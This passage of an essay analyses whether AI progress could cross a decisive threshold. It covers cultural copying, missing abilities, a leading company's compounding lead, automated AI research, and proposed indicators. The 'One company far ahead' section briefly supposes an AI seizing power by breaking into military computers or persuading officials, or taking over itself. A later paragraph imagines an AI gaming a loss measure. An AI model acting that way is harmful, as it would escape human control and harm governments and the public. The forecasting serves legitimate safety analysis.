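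Ngo also describes how culture could have its own threshold. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability p, the skill lasts an average of 1/(1 − p) generations. That is 10 generations at 90% and 20 at 95%, so a slight improvement in copying doubles the time people have to build on a skill. But AI is already past this threshold, because a model's owner can copy it perfectly.

The timing of the human leap also weakens the comparison. Magnus Vinding points out in *Chimps, Humans, and AI* (2020) that it came millions of years after our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. Modern science is only a few centuries old, and brains have hardly changed since it began. Much of the gap between what chimpanzees and modern humans can do therefore comes from accumulated knowledge, which an AI model gets from its training data. For this reason, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that language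 and science may not be thresholds for AI, but they think something else could be.

AI has also grown a great deal without such a leap. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, and an unofficial estimate gives GPT-4 about 1.8 trillion. That is roughly five fourfold increases in four years, each proportionally about as large as the step from a chimpanzee's brain to ours. Parameters are not equivalent to neurons, and the next increase could still produce a leap. But if the threshold could lie anywhere ahead despite this smooth record, the comparison with brains is little help in predicting when AI will reach it. The case for a threshold would be stronger if a model only slightly larger than its predecessor acquired a wide range of useful abilities that nobody had trained it for.

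### A missing ingredient

A developer might also cross a threshold by adding an ability that AI lacks. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest long-term memory or continuous learning. If models could learn on the job and share what they learned, progress that had looked slow in many occupations could speed up in all of them.

The size of the gain depends on whether new ideas and compute are substitutes or complements, a distinction Ngo draws. If they are substitutes, steady growth in compute keeps progress smooth even when ideas arrive irregularly. If they are complements, an idea does more when there is more compute to use it on, so a late discovery causes a larger jump than an early one. Ngo's best guess was that AI had moved from substitutes toward complements as researchers stopped building human knowledge into their programs by hand.

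The transformer fits the second case. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate that it is 352 times as efficient as the older design at 2023 training budgets. If nobody had thought of it until 2023, a single idea would have delivered the whole gain at once, equal to more than five years of algorithmic progress at threefold a year. But researchers introduced it in 2017, when its advantage was smaller, and the gain arrived gradually as they trained larger models.

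An idea of that importance might stay undiscovered for a couple of years. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) describes AI researcher Sholto Douglas's view that people could have invented the transformer two years earlier, because they already had its main component. Training compute has recently grown fivefold a year, and at that rate an idea delayed by two years arrives when developers have 25 times as much compute. That would be enough for a noticeable jump, but far less than a century of progress at once.

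Learning on the job is much less likely to be a surprise, since people in the field already know it is missing. Developers have partial substitutes, such as written notes and longer contexts, and will probably improve them in stages. Ngo also observes that an animal has to be good at everything it needs to survive, but an AI can be useful despite large gaps in its abilities if a person covers them. People can therefore get part of the value of a missing ability before the AI acquires it.

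Reasoning models are the nearest precedent for a decisive threshold, but they did not put time horizons several years ahead of the trend. To show convincingly that one ingredient was missing, a developer would have to train the same model with and without one new method, using the same compute, and find a gain equal to years of earlier progress on many unrelated tasks.

AI researchers might make such gains smaller in the long run, because few good ideas would stay unused for two years if millions of copies were searching for them. But the first thorough search could uncover a large backlog of them within months.

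### One company far ahead

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* describes a different kind of threshold, which depends on how far the leading project is ahead of everyone else. A project crosses it by gaining a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let it dominate the world. Bostrom reasoned that if the transition to superintelligence took days or weeks, two projects would probably not go through it at the same time, but if it took years or decades, several would.

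A constant lead in time can become a growing lead in ability. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, a company three months ahead has models with horizons 1.8 times as long as its rival's. If both companies then progress ten times as fast, the same three-month lead makes its models' horizons about 320 times as long. The rival may be following the same path and still have far less capable models on any given day. Some companies expect something like this. Pistillo and colleagues quote one prediction that, once models help build their successors, an early advantage could compound "into a durable lead in AI itself".

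However, rivals can try to catch up by hiring the leader's staff, working out its methods from published results, and training their models on the outputs of its products. Training on outputs stops working if the leader keeps its best models to itself, which it might do if they were worth more for doing research than as products.

Even with a huge lead in ability, the company would still depend on power stations, chip factories and a government that could seize its data centers. To gain power over the world, it would need an AI that could overcome those obstacles quickly, perhaps by breaking into military computers or persuading officials to cooperate. Christiano considers AI that powerful a serious near-term possibility. In Mowshowitz (2026), *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Patel summarises Christiano's estimate as a one-in-three chance, without a slowdown,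 of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year. The AI itself could take over, in which case the company would lose control too.

Someone who sees only a company's released models could miss the start of a runaway lead. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) shows that Anthropic's public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos followed by a return to the old pace. When the company's unreleased models are included, that explanation no longer works, and the estimated acceleration rises from about 1.7 to 1.9 times.

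Some evidence suggests that the race was still close in 2026. Genewein and colleagues cite candidate refutations of the same conjecture about 3-SAT by both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. If one company had held a decisive advantage, the other's model would presumably not have produced a candidate refutation too. But this was one problem in mathematics, and neither company has published enough about its internal models for anyone to measure how far apart they are.

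### From mathematics to AI research

Thresholds can also exist within a single field. Patel's example is mathematics, where AI struggled with high school competitions in 2024, won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, and solved a Millennium Prize problem in 2026. The same kind of ability then produced hundreds of other results. Patel calls this an avalanche and expects one in AI research next.

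Toby Ord objects that proving theorems is only part of mathematics, and he sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or discover profound new fields. Patel accepts this but thinks it matters less in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand their subject, so a new concept may be worth more than a hundred proofs. An AI company mostly wants a recipe that trains a better model, which it can use without understanding why it works. Patel also thinks that AI research rewards persistence and the ability to combine ideas from neighbouring fields, which current models have in abundance.

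In Patel's later replies to critics, the researcher Cindy Wu raises a harder problem. The goal of raising a score is easy to define, but someone first has to find a score that measures general ability and that a model can't raise by a trick. Wu thinks finding such a score is most of the work of building AGI. Patel answers that good measures already exist: the error in predicting unseen text, the speed at which a model learns an unfamiliar video game, or the number of open mathematical problems it can solve. Patel adds that methods developed for one task often work on others. Researchers built the transformer for translation and first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming.

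Events in 2026 give Wu's objection some support. Pretraining loss is Patel's clearest example of a measurable goal, but when OpenAI's loss began to fall about seven times faster, general capability did not speed up to match. An AI that optimised loss alone could greatly reduce it while making much less progress on anything people wanted. Several measures used together would be harder to game, though testing them would take more compute.

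AI research differs from mathematics mainly in how much it takes to test an idea. A computer can check a proof in hours, so 10,000 agents can pursue 10,000 ideas and quickly discard the ones that fail. To check a training method, researchers have to train a model, and a result at small scale may not hold at large scale. The avalanche could still happen if most improvements were testable in small experiments. Patel cites some evidence for this from a study with the Princeton student Jerry Han, which found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining since 2019 than better network designs did. Most of the data improvements came from better filtering and better ways of generating synthetic text, which are well-defined jobs for an AI researcher.

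If AI research did follow the pattern of mathematics, we should see a company make many separate improvements in training within a few months, without unusually fast growth in its compute. Heavy use of AI would not be enough evidence, because researchers can spend more on AI without discovering more. Patel notes, for example, that the top tenth of AI users among OpenAI's researchers increased their spending on coding agents from about $1,000 a day to more than $7,000 over the summer.

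Patel expects automated research to produce as much progress in one year as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6. Other well-informed people differ by less than one might expect. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, and Daniel Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Erdil, the more sceptical of the two, has a median date of 2040 for full automation, but he still thinks a rapid explosion is likely enough to plan for.

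### Whether many thresholds add up to one

Unlike a threshold in mathematics, a threshold in AI research could lead AI to cross the thresholds in other fields sooner. Suppose that each field has a level of effective compute at which AI suddenly becomes much more useful, and that these levels span a thousandfold range. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, AI crosses them all over three years. At a hundredfold a year, this takes 18 months, and at a thousandfold a year, 12 months. With enough acceleration, the changes in different fields would happen almost at once.

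In that case, automated AI research would be the decisive threshold, because crossing it would account for most of what followed. Without such an acceleration, AI would cross a series of thresholds in separate fields. Each could be dramatic and their combined effect would be large, but no single one would explain it.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also predicts much faster gains in mathematics and computer science than in fields that depend on physical experiments, such as particle physics and drug development, so advances in these fields would not arrive together. The paper describes a scenario in which the century after 1925 is compressed into ten years. In that scenario, about 200 days separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first test of an atomic bomb, and the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours. Each event would still require its own decision, but governments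 would have so little time between events that they might have to prepare for all of them beforehand, just as they would for a single threshold.

### Indicators

Until AI crosses a decisive threshold, the data may look exactly like continuous progress. A series of measurements is therefore more useful than a single one, especially if it includes unreleased models. The most informative measure would probably be research speed at constant compute. A company could test this by giving two similar teams the same number of chips for three months, one with the newest AI and the other with last year's, and comparing how much each improved training efficiency.

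Today's best figure, METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has accelerated 1.9 times, falls short of that because it allows compute to grow. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, so repeating the assessment in late 2027 would be a good test of whether the pace is still rising.

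| Indicator | Plateau | Continuous progress | Decisive threshold | Latest reading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leader's margin over rivals, including unreleased models | Shrinks as rivals reach the same limit | Stays at a few months of progress | Widens with each new model until rivals can't catch up | No public measurement; Anthropic's and OpenAI's models both produced candidate refutations of the 3-SAT conjecture in 2026 |
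| Size of one-step gains | Close to zero, even with much more compute | Usually less than a year of earlier progress | Several years of progress from one change, or ordinary gains at ever shorter intervals | No single model has moved time horizons ahead by several years |
| Breadth of gains | Few fields improve, then none | Fields improve at different times | Most fields improve together, including ones that developers did not target | Strongest where a computer can check the work; METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful |
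| Research speed at constant compute | Falls as ideas get harder to find | Steady, or rises slowly | Rises sharply once AI does nearly all the research | No public measurement; about 1.9 times the earlier pace at Anthropic with compute still growing |
| Share of research still done by people | Stops falling well above zero | Keeps falling, with a matching gradual rise in speed | Reaches zero, and research then accelerates sharply | In August 2026 Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and did none of it entirely without people |
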